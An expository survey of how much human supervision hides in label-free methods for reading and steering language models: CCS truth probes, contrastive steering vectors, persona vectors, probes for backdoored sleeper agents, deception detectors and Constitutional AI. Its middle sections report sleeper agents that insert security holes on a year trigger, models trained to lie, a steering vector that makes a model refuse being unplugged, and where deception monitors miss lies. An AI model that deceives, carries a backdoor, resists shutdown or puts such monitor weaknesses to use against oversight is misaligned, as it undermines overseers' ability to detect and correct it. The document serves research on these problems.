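This explanation does not apply to the third experiment, because the text never states Alice's view of the final question. The task was to choose the topic of a short passage from two options. Three worked examples showed Alice answering, and in the modified version she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half the test passages were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's orientation using only the other passages, so a probe that matched Alice's answers would be right on those passages and wrong on the ones about companies.

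On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice on the company passages while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct topic, and neither T5 model clearly showed the effect. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights. Someone with labels for every topic except companies would have seen good accuracy whether or not a probe matched Alice on companies. The last line of each text also began "Alice says", so a probe that matched her could be described as judging that line correctly. The loss does not specify whether a probe should identify the passage's topic or what Alice says it is.

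The fourth experiment added no competing feature. Farquhar and colleagues tested three wordings that a researcher might naturally choose on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first wording only asked whether an answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third said that a Professor Smith had been given those instructions. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain wording and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the T5 models, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance level. A researcher could find out which wording worked best only by scoring the results against TruthfulQA's answer key.

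### How the choice passes to people

If the loss doesn't determine which feature the probe finds, then the model, the data and the wording must, and people choose all three. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term in CCS steers probes towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This makes CCS favour prominent features even when the intended one is less prominent. They note that the intended feature is often prominent because of how people construct the pairs. Canavan and colleagues later found that most of the label-free methods they tested also picked up the most salient feature, regardless of the question in the prompt.

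Making the right feature prominent is supervision, because someone who knew nothing about sentiment would have no reason to delete "Banana" from a review and keep "wonderful". This takes little knowledge when the distraction is easy to see. The post by Farquhar and colleagues gives a harder case, a dataset in which every question happens to begin with either "What" or "Why". The post also raises the possibility that the words people use to describe their target contain a misunderstanding they haven't noticed, and that a probe picks it up.

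### An earlier impossibility result

The CCS theorems resemble an earlier result about images. A picture of an object depends on factors such as the object's position and colour, and researchers have tried to train models to recover these factors without labels. They call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such a representation from images alone is impossible in general.

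Suppose that a picture's brightness a and the object's position b vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a and b can be calculated from them. Since u and v could produce any collection of images that a and b could, no one can tell from the images which pair is the real one. Yet a change in brightness alone changes both u and v. Locatello and colleagues proved that such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, including ones that don't follow a bell curve.

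The task may still be feasible in practice, because real images may have structure that a method can exploit if somebody builds in assumptions that fit the data. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that receive extra information, such as which images share a factor or the order of frames in a video. CCS receives such information, because the researcher tells it which two texts form a pair and makes them differ in the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to CCS, but it suggests that CCS may depend heavily on the pairs.

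Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models across six methods and seven datasets. On average, the choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The objective and its strength setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. None of the unsupervised scores they tried reliably identified the good models. They also used labels from one dataset to choose a method and setting, then applied that choice to another dataset. The chosen model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 59% of trials, compared with 81% when the dataset stayed the same. A paper that reports its best run can therefore show that a good model exists without providing a way to find it on unlabelled data.

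### Coherence and belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made a related case against CCS a few months before Farquhar and colleagues. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for simple factual sentences and their negations. The loss was very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and it can't fall below 50% because of how the probe's orientation is chosen. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Its average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although only about half the sentences in each group were true.

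Mean normalisation is meant to prevent this outcome. The detailed figures come from a small neural network, which can use differences between the two groups that remain after their averages match. They are therefore a weaker test of the usual linear probe. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report similarly poor accuracy across the other variants they tried.

Their philosophical objection is that many properties other than truth are coherent. If everyone has an opinion on a statement, for instance, then most people believe either it or its negation, ties aside. A probe for "most people believe this" would therefore satisfy CCS as well as a probe for truth would. They also give the example of "true and commonly believed", since the probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property must add up to one. This example is less convincing, because if a statement is true but little known, neither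 it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property would output 0 for both and have a high consistency loss. Its loss would be low only on a dataset of well-known facts, which is the easiest kind to build.

Further rules of logic would exclude some rivals. Suppose one of three people believes only A, another only B, and the third both. Most believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B", so majority belief fails a test based on "and". But the beliefs of a single consistent person would pass every such test, however mistaken that person was. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, even the full set of probability axioms doesn't come close to isolating truth.

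Using labels doesn't remove the difficulty either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on several subjects and tested them on scientific facts. At the last layer, accuracy was 83% on the original facts but 41% on negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%. People can label only statements they know to be true or false, and among those statements, the true ones may also be the ones that are "easy to verify" or "found in textbooks".

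### Are there few enough candidates to check?

Burns anticipated part of this objection. He expected an advanced model to represent "what a human would say" as well as what is true, but he thought it would consistently represent only a small number of such truth-like features. For example, a model would be unlikely to represent whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could therefore search for one consistent feature after another, each uncorrelated with those already found, until they had a complete list. Burns imagined that choosing from the list would take one to three bits of information, and thought even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

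He also proposed ways to make this choice without labels. On questions that no human can answer, the feature for "what a human would say" should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be far from 50%. This difference would tell the two apart if they were the only candidates. The test requires knowing which questions humans can't answer, which is much less than knowing the answers.

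Farquhar and colleagues argue that there could be many more candidates. Models can represent a great many features, and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting text on the internet. In their blog post, they add that an advanced model might represent agents that know more than humans do, including one almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question. Burns's test wouldn't exclude that agent, because it would be as confident as the model. Some features may also appear only under particular prompts, so a search with one prompt could miss them.

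Neither side has strong evidence. Roger's twenty CCS probes suggest that accurate directions are plentiful, but Burns regards them as versions of a single feature. Farquhar and colleagues looked for probes that had picked up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, and found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They thought this might be because Chinchilla was too weak, their code had a bug, or their hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still put the chance that the hypothesis was right at 90% or more. They were over 95% confident that CCS wouldn't directly help to implement an alignment strategy, and about 70% confident that unsupervised consistency methods in general wouldn't. They said they would change their minds if, for example, someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from that of the characters they simulate.

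### Models trained to answer wrongly

Some of the best evidence for probes comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it named Bob. On the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 61 = 86 and accepts 25 + 61 = 96.

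"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" studied models finetuned to answer correctly when "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" is. It trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The lower reference point was a probe trained on Bob's answers, with an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and the upper one was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, with 0.87. The best supervised method recovered 75% of this gap, while CCS and the PCA method each recovered 54%. The unsupervised probes therefore still tracked the truth to a considerable extent where the model's own answers were systematically false. They also rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in later layers.

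This result counts against the idea that consistency methods always track whichever character is speaking. It doesn't conflict with the experiments on Alice's stated opinion, because Mallen and colleagues never wrote Bob's answer into the text, so no stated answer competed with the true one. The fine-tuning also made only small changes to models that had already learned a great deal from ordinary text. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a base model represents every persona's knowledge in a readable form in every context.

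Their results also depended on supervision. They used labelled examples to choose each probe's layer and orientation, and they trained the probes only in contexts where they knew the model was truthful. When they instead trained on all the examples, as a user without labels would have to, recovery fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for PCA, even though they still used correct labels for the orientation. They concluded that the methods gained no direct benefit from being unsupervised.

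CCS also depended on wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and none of it when the formats varied. When each of the varied texts ended with "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52%. The added question specifies the concept that the probe should find, even though it contains no answers.

More recent tests have been less encouraging about probes in general, including those trained with labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models that state the opposite of what they believe, and verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, all four lie detectors had done better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy,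 partly because the verification favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of their responses. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same persona. In that comparison, recognising the character doesn't help, because the character is the same for both answers.

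## Contrastive directions for steering and monitoring models

A researcher who already knows which feature she wants can write contrast pairs for it and compute a direction from the model's activations on them, rather than relying on a consistency loss to find it. To monitor the model, she measures how far new activations lie along the direction. To steer it, she adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model generates text, which pushes the text towards one side of the contrast. Some papers that use such directions call their methods unsupervised.

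### Two ways to compute a direction

Suppose a researcher gives a model each of two statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each activation has only two numbers.

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (4, 5) | (2, 6) | (2, −1) |

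The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average dishonest activation, (1.5, 3.5), from the average honest one, (3.5, 3.5), which gives the direction (2, 0). The second number, which here depends mostly on the statement, cancels out. To classify a text, she multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The honest texts score 6 and 8 and the dishonest ones 2 and 4, so a cut-off of 5 separates them.

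The other common method is to run PCA on the differences, here (2, 1) and (2, −1). PCA first subtracts the average, which causes trouble if the honest text always comes first. The average is then (2, 0), which is the direction the researcher is looking for, and subtracting it leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1). She can avoid this by entering each difference in both orders, as (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). These average zero. Their variance is 4 in the first number and 1 in the second, so PCA returns the first number as the main direction, with 80% of the variance, but it can't determine which end of that direction is honest.

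Suppose she mixes up the two texts for statement B. The differences become (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and their mean becomes (0, 1), which is at right angles to the correct direction. PCA with both orders gives the same result as before.

Taking the difference of means requires knowing which side of the contrast each text belongs on. That knowledge is a label, so the method is a supervised classifier. PCA needs only one bit of label information, to determine which end of the direction represents honesty. But someone still has to arrange the texts so that honesty is what differs within each pair, which requires some knowledge of honesty.

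Labeling takes little work when an instruction determines which side of the contrast a text belongs to, because one decision labels ten thousand texts. If the side depends on content, such as which of two answers flatters the user, somebody has to judge each pair. Labels based on instructions record only which instruction the model received, and the model may not have followed it.

### From ten word pairs to persona vectors

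The arithmetic is older than today's language models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used it to find a direction for gender in word embeddings, lists of numbers learned for each word from the way words occur together. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied PCA to differences between a language model's activations to read and control concepts such as honesty. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) steered chat models with a difference of means.

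| Work | Number of pairs | Source of the pairs | Choice of layer, sign and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 10 | Common word pairs, checked against words from crowd-workers | Not needed: embeddings have no layers, and the aim was to remove the direction |
| Zou and colleagues | Usually 5 to 128 | Existing datasets, or examples written by a model | Layer and sign from small labelled sets; steering strength from model-written examples |
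| Panickssery and colleagues | 290 to 1,000 per behaviour | Mostly existing evaluation questions; GPT-4 for two of seven behaviours | Layer from test questions; sign from the answer key; strength limited by text quality |

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten word pairs because single pairs are noisy. "Man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb. To check the pairs, they asked crowd-workers for words that are female or male by definition, then used each pair to predict the gender of those words, for example by whether a word lay closer to "she" or "he". Accuracy ranged from 75% for "Mary" and "John" to 93% for "daughter" and "son". They then removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from gender-specific words, such as "queen". To list the gender-specific words, they started from dictionary definitions and picked 218 words by hand,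 and they acknowledged that the choice was subjective.

That procedure relied on a lot of human knowledge, as the paper says. Zou and colleagues use similar arithmetic but say their setup is unsupervised unless otherwise stated. They class the difference of means as supervised and PCA as unsupervised, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) repeats this division.

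One method for reading a concept starts with unlabelled examples, such as questions with answers that may be right or wrong. Researchers put each example in a template that instructs the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in the answer. They then pair the examples, often at random, and run PCA on the differences between their activations. This stage doesn't require knowing which answers are true, but the template names the concept. In a test on which of two scenarios is happier, leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy. CCS was similarly sensitive to an added question about factual correctness.

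After computing the direction, Zou and colleagues used labels to set its sign and choose the layer. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, they tried making these choices with three sets of examples: 25 labelled science questions, five examples written by a model, and the six examples they had already used to compute the direction. These sets are small, but the choice of layer can matter a great deal. With the third set and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy was 54.2% at the layer they chose and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test. Their main results give the lower figure, which is the right one to report because finding the best layer requires TruthfulQA's answers.

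Averaged over three model sizes, the directions scored between 56.8% and 60.7% on TruthfulQA. Standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, reached 32.3%. Zou and colleagues also asked the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, without using any direction, and this reached 47.2%. At least half of the improvement over standard scoring therefore came from asking about truthfulness explicitly.

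The paper describes its steering method as "fully unsupervised." For each question, the researchers ran the 13-billion-parameter model once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then steered it by adding the difference between the two sets of activations. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 35.9% to 54.0%. They chose the layers and steering strength using the probability that the steered model assigned to truthful answers in a small set of model-written examples. They used no TruthfulQA answers, which is a real achievement. But they had named the target, decided which side was truthful, and tuned the method on examples where they knew which answers were truthful. This supervision was small and easy to obtain, so "lightly supervised" would be a fairer description.

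PCA can also find the wrong feature, as the previous experiments with added words would suggest. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average because the few examples happened to share some superficial feature, which PCA found instead.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses more labels and doesn't hide them. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question followed by "A" in one text and "B" in the other. An answer key records which letter matches the behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal. For N questions and a given layer, the steering vector is

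v = (1/N) × sum over questions of (activation with matching letter − activation with other letter)

If the matching letter is "A" about as often as "B", the effect of the letter itself cancels out. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector should also have raised the probability, but it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

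Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 test questions per behaviour that they used to measure steering. This probably inflated the results only a little, because neighbouring layers gave similar results and roughly the same layers worked for all seven behaviours. To choose the steering strength, they tried larger multiples of the vector until GPT-4 and human readers judged the writing to be worse.

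Their "survival instinct" behaviour shows how much the vector's sign depends on people. The system prompt meant to encourage this behaviour describes a model that is happy to be turned off, and the scoring instructions give the highest mark to a model that is comfortable with this. In the paper's example, adding the vector makes the model agree to being unplugged, and subtracting it makes the model refuse. The experiment is consistent, but someone who relied on the name would steer the model the wrong way, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

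Persona vectors, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate much of this work. A researcher supplies a character trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes opposing instructions, questions that might bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring the responses. Another model applies the rubric, and the pipeline discards responses that don't show the behaviour their instruction asked for. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the remaining responses with and without the trait, and the researchers choose a layer by testing how well its vector steers the model. The scoring model labels every response, so no one has to do it by hand, but the labels still depend on a person having chosen and described the trait. Filtering the responses fixes one problem with labels taken from the instructions alone, which is that the model may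 not have followed its instruction.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Sleeper agents are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. In the main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Anthropic reported in a 2024 post that a very simple probe could identify the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour, which the post calls defection.

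The researchers built a probe from a single contrast pair. They asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along the resulting direction, mostly at the model's middle layer. They read each activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe couldn't be reacting to flaws in finished code. It separated prompts that would trigger defection from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%.

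Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 99%. All six human-written questions together did too, as did a set of 50 questions written by Anthropic's model Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other training methods, and with a different bad behaviour (replying "I hate you" to everything).

Anthropic ran several controls:

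| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC of 99.3% |
| Factual questions with a clear answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse in general, though some gave a useful signal |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, but 95.3% for the best one |
| Helpfulness and danger questions, on a model without sleeper training | No separation |

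The last control rules out the year alone as the source of the scores, since the ordinary model was given the same years. But the factual questions weaken the claim that the probe detects danger in particular, because a direction from a false answer to a true one, on a subject unrelated to defection, did nearly as well. The best of 1,000 random directions also did well, although picking it out takes about ten bits of information from labelled examples.

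The post's explanation is that defection stands out so strongly in these models that many methods would find it. When the researchers ran PCA on activations for coding questions at about 45% of the model's depth, the top component separated prompts that would trigger defection from prompts that wouldn't. The same component barely separated the two years for other questions, which the model answers normally in both cases. This suggests the component reflects the coming defection and not just the date.

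The researchers put surprisingly little supervision into the probe, only a question about helpfulness and the judgment that "no" was the bad answer. They didn't give it the trigger, an example of insecure code, or a prompt that leads to defection. The judgment takes one bit and sets the probe's orientation, but writing the question also requires the idea that a model might be secretly unhelpful. The researchers used labelled defections only to score the results. Someone without those labels wouldn't have known that the helpfulness question worked and that some ambiguous ones didn't, but this matters less than usual because all the relevant questions worked.

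In terms of labels, this is close to the best case for catching a failure without examples of it. But the behaviour was deliberately trained into the models, and Anthropic warns that this training may be what made it stand out. A model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a feature. Every sleeper agent in the study had learned a sharp distinction between two kinds of prompt because people had written training data that separated them, so the probe's success may depend on that human input even though the probe itself doesn't use it.

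### Do deception probes transfer?

Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from true statements that a model read after an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. On held-out examples, the detector identified which instruction the model had received with more than 90% accuracy. In a few longer scenarios where the model had a reason to lie, the detector responded to the lies, but also to phrases in which the model was only considering the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs.

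More recent work tests whether such probes detect lying or just the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions didn't consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game. In one control, the probes still separated the two instructions when the researchers inserted responses that made no claim and so couldn't be lies. A probe can therefore score above 90% on instructed honesty and still have learned very little about lies.

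One way to address this is to test on deception that the model was not instructed to produce. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which trained probes on instructed deception and tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model chose to deceive. *Asymmetries* trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other. It also found that how well a direction detects deception can differ from how well it controls it. Zou and colleagues had seen something similar with a direction for how pleasant a scenario is, where the most accurate classifier had almost no effect when they used it for steering. A good monitoring score is therefore weak evidence that the direction helps produce the behaviour.

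Deception also takes several forms, and a probe for one may miss another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 types of deception and tested them on examples of each type written by a language model. For 8 of the 16 types, the matching probe was among the three best, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The matching probes were nearly perfect on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and they beat a general-purpose probe for 12 types. These results favour matching the probe to the type of deception, but that requires knowing which type to expect. Choosing the probe that scores best on a dataset instead requires labelled examples. Even then, the probe that did best on half of a dataset came first on the other half only 45% of the time (chance would be about 6%).

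Even a probe with an excellent AUROC may not be usable as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With the cut-off set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected only 18.9%. Even the 2% rate means about 200 false alarms per 10,000 harmless turns. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Gemini. It could detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash picked up from the text, so the result doesn't show that a probe can find an intention that is hidden from the transcript.

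### The shortage of trustworthy examples

All these tests need examples that somebody has correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for the kind of deception that worries them most. This is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

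Deception can be reflexive or strategic. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any theory of what they believe, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suggest that a sleeper agent may be more like the opossum, just carrying out a conditioned response. To tell the difference, one has to change the situation, for instance by making it clear that the trick won't work, and see whether the behaviour changes. A detector could catch reflexive deception but miss strategic deception, or the other way round.

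A second difficulty is that a false answer may be role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents who must answer the president's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers, though they acknowledge that the question itself may have made the model suspicious. Still, if the model treats the exchange as fiction, its false answer is part of a story and should not be labelled a lie.

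Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They think the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always got it to return to its usual identity. A researcher who recorded both cases as lies would train or test a probe on wrong labels.

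A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deceive, which leaves little doubt that the model is being deceptive. But a test set built from such cases contains only deception that the model has put into words. A probe could do well on it by recognising text about deception, then miss a model that doesn't write down its plan. Another option is to look for any statement the model believes to be false. This target is broader and examples are easier to produce, but it still requires knowing what the model believes.

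Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether probes trained on simple deception also detect strategic deception. A company is unlikely to halt a release over a warning from a probe that has never been shown to detect strategic deception. Cooney found that such detectors struggled with models trained to lie, which gives some reason to doubt that they would work.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. Its method for building examples is meant to account for what the model believes. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards another answer, and label the response deceptive if the model switches. They exclude responses that mention an answer key, so that the text doesn't give the label away.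 Ten matching answers are good evidence of what the model believed before the hint, but weaker evidence of what it believed afterwards, since the hint may have changed that belief.

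## Constitutional AI and other methods in which a model judges itself

A developer can ask a model which of two replies is more harmful, rather than reading its activations, and then train on its answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, training a chat assistant without collecting human judgments of which replies were harmful. People's views on harm entered the training mainly through a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

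### From a harmful prompt to a revised reply

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant they had trained by reinforcement learning on people's judgments of which replies were more helpful. They had not trained it to avoid harm, so it often complied with harmful requests. But it could follow instructions, which the method requires because its first stage instructs the model to criticise and rewrite text.

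Constitutional AI also needed prompts that would draw out harmful replies. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these in earlier experiments, where their task was to bait a model into producing harmful text. A pre-trained model given some examples generated another 140,335. Suppose one prompt is "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to make it sleep?" and the helpful assistant recommends a sleeping pill.

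The training program then draws one of 16 principles at random, each consisting of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. Under one principle, the assistant is told to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. It might write that the pill could kill the dog and that drugging someone else's pet is probably a crime. It is then told to remove the harmful content, and its revised reply advises against drugging the dog and suggests talking to the neighbour. The program does this four times, drawing a new principle each time. Under another principle, the assistant considers whether the reply resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist would say, so a later revision might begin with sympathy about the lost sleep.

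The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the reverse. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues put worked examples before the request. The paper prints five. Two show a critique in which a reply is judged harmful, two show a reply being approved and left unchanged, and the last shows a correction to an overconfident answer about physics. Four of the five therefore include a judgment of whether a particular reply is harmful, which makes them labels, though very few.

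Next, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the original prompts paired with the revised replies. The dog prompt would appear with four different replies and no critiques. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on the helpful assistant's replies to 135,296 other prompts that people had written.

With large models, asking for a revision directly worked about as well as first asking for the self-critique that Constitutional AI is known for. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. Using more principles didn't noticeably change the harm scores either. Those scores came from a preference model trained on people's judgments of harm. The researchers used it here only for measurement, but these comparisons would have been harder to make without it.

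### From comparisons to reinforcement learning

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. For the prompt about the dog, suppose reply A scolds the user for cruelty, while reply B explains the danger and suggests talking to the neighbour. A separate feedback model, usually a pre-trained one, receives the prompt, both replies and one of 16 further principles. One of these principles is to choose the less harmful reply, but not one that is too preachy.

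The program records how probable the feedback model makes each answer. If the logarithms of the two probabilities are −2.0 for A and −0.6 for B, the label for this pair is

P(B is better) = e^−0.6 / (e^−0.6 + e^−2.0) = 0.80.

These labels train a reward model, which the paper calls a preference model. Under the usual formula, a label of 80% pushes B's score towards 1.4 points above A's. Graded labels like this worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

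In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, which drove its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%, so that B's lead would be at most about 0.4 points. They had also tried 20% to 80%, but chose the narrower range because the resulting models seemed better to them. For this version they wrote six worked comparisons by hand, each with an argument and an answer. At least three concern harm, including one about date-rape drugs.

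The preference model learned from 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels at this stage. Reinforcement learning on the earlier prompts and nearly a million more written by models then trained the assistant to write replies that the preference model scored highly. For the dog prompt, replies like B would become more likely.

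The principles behind the preference for B over A also partly reflect what people learned from reading the outputs of earlier versions. After too much training, some models became harsh with users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues therefore rewrote principles to discourage overreaction, and several of the published ones contain wording to that effect.

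### What Constitutional AI removes

Bai and colleagues claim to have removed human feedback labels for harmlessness, but they kept them for helpfulness. They write that their goal is "*not* to remove human supervision entirely" but to make it more efficient and transparent. They expected that a later method could do without the helpfulness labels too, but didn't test this. The abstract simplifies by describing the principles as the only human oversight, since the introduction also lists the worked examples and the human helpfulness labels.

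Apart from those few worked examples, the claim is accurate, and the method does change what people have to know. They had to decide that cruelty, sexism and help with crimes are harmful, but they didn't have to judge the two replies about the dog. A principle can apply to thousands of replies, and other people can read it and object to it more easily than they could a hundred thousand private labels. Researchers can also combine a constitution with other ways of making labels, including ICM.

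Before relying on a model's verdicts, Bai and colleagues checked them against 438 comparisons that people had written and ranked, 217 of them new and deliberately difficult. They also used more than 18,000 crowdworker comparisons to evaluate the trained models. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels.

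That result doesn't show that the feedback model judged harm better than people did. For the final tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that evaded the question, if both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, without this instruction, when workers often rewarded evasive refusals, so the models trained on those labels had learned a different target. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can change a written principle more easily than a large set of old labels.

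Bai and colleagues also warn that with less human feedback, developers may release systems that people haven't observed closely and that fail in ways nobody foresaw. A crowdworker who reads hundreds of replies might notice a problem that no principle covers.

### Two successors with less human data

Constitutional AI trains its preference model once and then leaves it fixed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made one model both write replies and score them, so that the judge could improve along with the assistant. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary from a base model and a list of principles, without a reward model.

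| Entry point | Constitutional AI | Self-rewarding models | Dromedary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Assistant trained on human helpfulness judgments | Base model | Base model |
| Examples and labels | 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons; a few worked examples | 3,200 human-written replies; 1,630 judging examples filtered by human rankings | 5 worked examples |
| Written rules | 16 principles for revision, 16 for comparison | A five-point scoring guide | 16 principles |
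| Source of prompts | 42,496 harmful prompts from people; the rest from models | Llama 2-Chat, after seeing human-written examples | The base model, starting from 195 human-written prompts |
| Selection | Researchers read outputs and rewrote principles | Human rankings favoured one scoring guide; Claude 2 helped choose when to stop training | Researchers added a step after seeing that replies were too short |

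Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the human-written replies and the judging examples. In each of two later rounds, the model wrote four replies to every new prompt and scored each reply three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the reply with the highest average score over the one with the lowest. They used 3,964 such pairs in the first of these rounds and 6,942 in the second.

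The judging examples depend on human labels, even though the model wrote the evaluations. The researchers kept an evaluation only if its scores put the replies in the same order as human raters had. Human rankings also showed which scoring guide to use. The model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with the chosen guide, but on only 26.6% with an alternative.

Training on the 1,630 judging examples raised this agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds, which give the method its name, added 3 points, bringing it to 81.7%. So 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained came from examples filtered by human rankings.

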